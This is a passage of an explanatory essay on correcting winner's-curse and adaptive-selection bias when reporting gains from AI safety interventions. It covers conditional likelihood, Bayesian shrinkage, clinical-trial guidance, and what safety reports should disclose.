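A statistician can also calculate how much the selection distorted a score and remove the distortion. In the running example's invented results, B led the first round with a measured gain of 15 points, and C was second with 9. Given C's score, B could only have led by scoring above 9. B's score therefore comes from a bell curve with everything below 9 cut off, which has a higher average than the full curve.

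Berman and colleagues describe how *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) uses this fact. Its method finds the true gain for which the observed score would be the median of the truncated curve. Among studies that B wins, the resulting estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low.

For B this gives 14.3 points, which is hardly any correction. But if C had scored 14 instead of 9, the estimate for B would fall to about 1.3 points. If a winner's true gain were far below the cut-off and extreme luck had carried it over, we would expect it to clear the cut-off only narrowly. The method can therefore make very large corrections when scores are nearly tied, and its confidence intervals can become infinitely long.

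Andrews and his co-authors address this with a hybrid method. It first calculates a wide interval that is valid whichever intervention wins, then considers only true values inside it. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid's intervals were often wider than necessary, but they contained the true value too rarely when results were pass/fail and samples were small. For such data, they recommend their own method, based on empirical likelihood. It calculates how much one would have to reweight the observed results to make the best option's average equal a proposed value, and keeps the values that need only mild reweighting.

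To address the downward bias, Nie and colleagues condition on every choice that a bandit algorithm made. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the values that make the observed results most probable. Their conditional version divides that probability by the chance that the algorithm would have made the same series of choices if those values were true. A set of values then doesn't score higher for explaining results that the algorithm's choices already made likely.

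Their method needs the exact allocation rule, and the developer must add random noise to the algorithm's comparisons before each choice. Without noise, the likelihood has sharp edges that make the best values very hard to find. In simulations of 8 to 40 tests, between 2% and 18% of the original bias remained. The table shows mean squared errors for the epsilon-greedy rule, as percentages of the plain average's:

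| Options and tests | Second result kept for reporting | Probability weights | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options, 8 tests | 123% | 295% | 76% |
| 2 options, 16 tests | 123% | 244% | 52% |
| 5 options, 20 tests | 123% | 399% | 94% |
| 5 options, 40 tests | 135% | 290% | 62% |

The conditional method is the only one of the three that reduced both bias and error. The added noise probably explains part of this improvement. Its scale equaled the standard deviation of a single score, which was four times the gap between the best two options. With that much noise, a greedy algorithm that knew the true values of two such options would still test the worse one 44% of the time. That is close to fixed allocation, which would have reduced the bias even without the conditional method. The method also can't correct results that a developer has already collected, because the noise must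 be there from the start.

### Shrinking towards a prior

Many Bayesian statisticians would not condition on the choices. Bowden and Trippa explain why, although their own aim is to remove bias in the ordinary sense. The probability of everything that happened in an adaptive study is the probability of each result, given the treatment the patient received, multiplied by the probability of each allocation, given the results so far. The allocation probabilities depend only on data already observed and not on the true success rates, so they can be dropped from the likelihood without changing which rates fit the data best.

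In Bayesian statistics, data affect conclusions only through the likelihood. The analyst combines it with a prior, a distribution that describes how large gains of this kind usually are. If the prior and the chance errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of an intervention's gain, called the posterior mean, is

w × measured gain + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error of the measured gain. Poorly measured gains move further towards the prior mean.

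Suppose that the prior in the running example has a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 3. The winner's 400 tests have a standard error of 2.3 points, so its score gets a weight of 0.63. A dropped intervention has only 100 tests, and its weight is 0.30. For the invented run this gives:

| Intervention | Tests | Measured gain | Weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 points | 0.30 | 8.8 points |
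| B | 400 | 11.5 points | 0.63 | 10.9 points |
| C | 100 | 9 points | 0.30 | 9.7 points |
| D | 100 | 8 points | 0.30 | 9.4 points |

The calculation lowers the winner's score and raises the losers' scores, so it counteracts both biases. If true gains vary as the prior assumes, it removes both completely. B's posterior mean of 10.9 points is then its average true gain among all studies that produce exactly these results. The studies B wins and the studies it loses can each be divided into groups with identical results. Because the posterior mean is right on average within every group, it is also right on average across B's wins and across its losses, and no further adjustment for testing or picking is necessary.

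Frequentists reply that nobody knows the right prior. Suppose interventions of this kind typically gain 4 points, while the developer assumes 10. The prior alone then raises each dropped intervention's score by about 0.7 × 6 = 4 points, far more than the bias it was meant to correct. A developer's optimism about safety methods would therefore inflate the published figures.

Even with a correct prior, estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only on average over many interventions. If an intervention's true gain is 16 points, two standard deviations above the prior mean, its posterior mean after 400 tests will average only 13.8. The estimate therefore understates that intervention's gain on average, and would understate it more with fewer tests.

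Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores themselves. In the invented run, the four first-round gains have a variance of 15, while chance alone would produce about 21. The method described by Berman and colleagues would therefore treat the interventions as equally effective and estimate each gain at 9.5 points. The interventions are in fact equally effective here, but four scores are too few to estimate reliably how much interventions vary. If their true gains had a standard deviation of 3 points, the method would still find no differences in about 45% of studies.

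A search with 150 candidates gives a much better estimate of the spread, but when all candidates answer the same items, they share any luck that comes from those items. Hu and Tang had their loops estimate how much of the spread between candidates was real and shrink each accepted gain accordingly. Over 151 runs with 16 selection items, this removed most of the average overstatement, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage of this kind can't detect the shared luck because it compares candidates with each other.

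### When a correction changes the decision

A developer who will adopt the best intervention in any case gains nothing by correcting its score, because the loss from adopting a worse option depends only on which one the developer picks. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, picking the option with the highest uncorrected average was the best policy by this measure, whatever the gap between the options. Splitting the data made the choice worse.

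Shrinkage can change the ranking of interventions that have had unequal numbers of tests. With the prior above, a measured gain of 12 points from 100 tests shrinks to 10.6, which is below B's 10.9. Such a result is a good reason to test that intervention more.

A correction is most useful when the size of the gain matters. For example, an intervention may also make the model refuse more harmless requests, and the developer must decide whether the gain is worth it. An inflated score may then lead the developer to accept those refusals for too small a gain. But most corrections increase random error, and Berman and colleagues warn that an improvement may become impossible to distinguish from none. A developer could then reject an intervention that is worth adopting.

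No method was best for every purpose in their simulations. Cross-fitting was best at reducing bias in the winner's own score when options were similar, and shrinkage often had the smallest mean squared error. When the gap between options reached 0.8 standard deviations of a single result, they recommended making no correction. For pass/fail tests with failure rates near 30%, that gap is about 37 percentage points. However, the simulations behind this advice used at most 100 results in total, and with more tests the winner's curse becomes negligible at much smaller gaps.

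### What the guidance for clinical trials advises

Robertson and colleagues reviewed 145 papers on estimation in adaptive trials and found no estimator that suits every design. In a single trial, methods that only reduce the bias often give estimates closer to the truth than methods that remove it completely. A treatment can also pass the trial's significance test even though its corrected benefit looks unconvincing.

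They found that statisticians can calculate median-unbiased estimates for some trials that change their sample size without a complete plan, which other methods don't allow. This is especially relevant to AI developers, who seldom write down a rule in advance. However, the calculation can be complicated and still requires a formal record of each stage.

Regulators put more emphasis on avoiding bias. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, released its draft *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* for public consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September as non-binding recommendations. According to Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, the draft calls for an estimate that is reliable and matches the "estimand of interest", the exact quantity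 that the trial sets out to measure. For a safety gain, that means deciding beforehand whether the figure describes a named intervention, the average one or the winner.

The draft guideline does not settle the dispute over priors. Bretz and colleagues explain that the usual approach to limiting false positives remains frequentist, with separate considerations for Bayesian designs. On its page about the guideline, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) invites further examples of where Bayesian methods could be useful.

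### What a safety report should disclose

A report doesn't have to choose one correction for all its readers if it gives them enough to make their own. For the invented run, a short table would do:

| Intervention | First round | Tests after the choice | Pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points (100 tests) | none | 6 points |
| B | 15 points (100 tests) | 10.3 points (300 tests) | 11.5 points |
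| C | 9 points (100 tests) | none | 9 points |
| D | 8 points (100 tests) | none | 8 points |

The laboratory that already uses C would use the figure of 9 points, which has a standard error of 4.6. Someone interested in this type of intervention would average the first-round gains and get 9.5 points. A user of the released model would use B's fresh score of 10.3 points, which has a standard error of 2.6. Hu and Tang likewise recommend reporting a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection in self-improvement studies.

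The table should list every intervention the developer tried, including those that failed early and variants of the winner, because the winner's curse grows with the number of interventions tried. It should also include reruns, especially discarded ones.

The number of tests for each intervention, and for the baseline, shows where retesting could have corrected an unlucky low score. Readers with their own prior also need these counts to calculate the weights. If several interventions were tested on the same items, the report should include this, because their errors are then related and repeated tests on those items provide less information than tests on new items.

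The developer should also state the rule for retesting and stopping, and ideally write it down before seeing the first result. In the running example, the rule "the leader after 100 tests gets 300 more" is enough to work out the direction of each bias. If the rule involved chance, recording the probabilities makes weighting possible later. If there was no rule, the report can still give the date of each batch of tests, the scores known at the time and the reason for running more.
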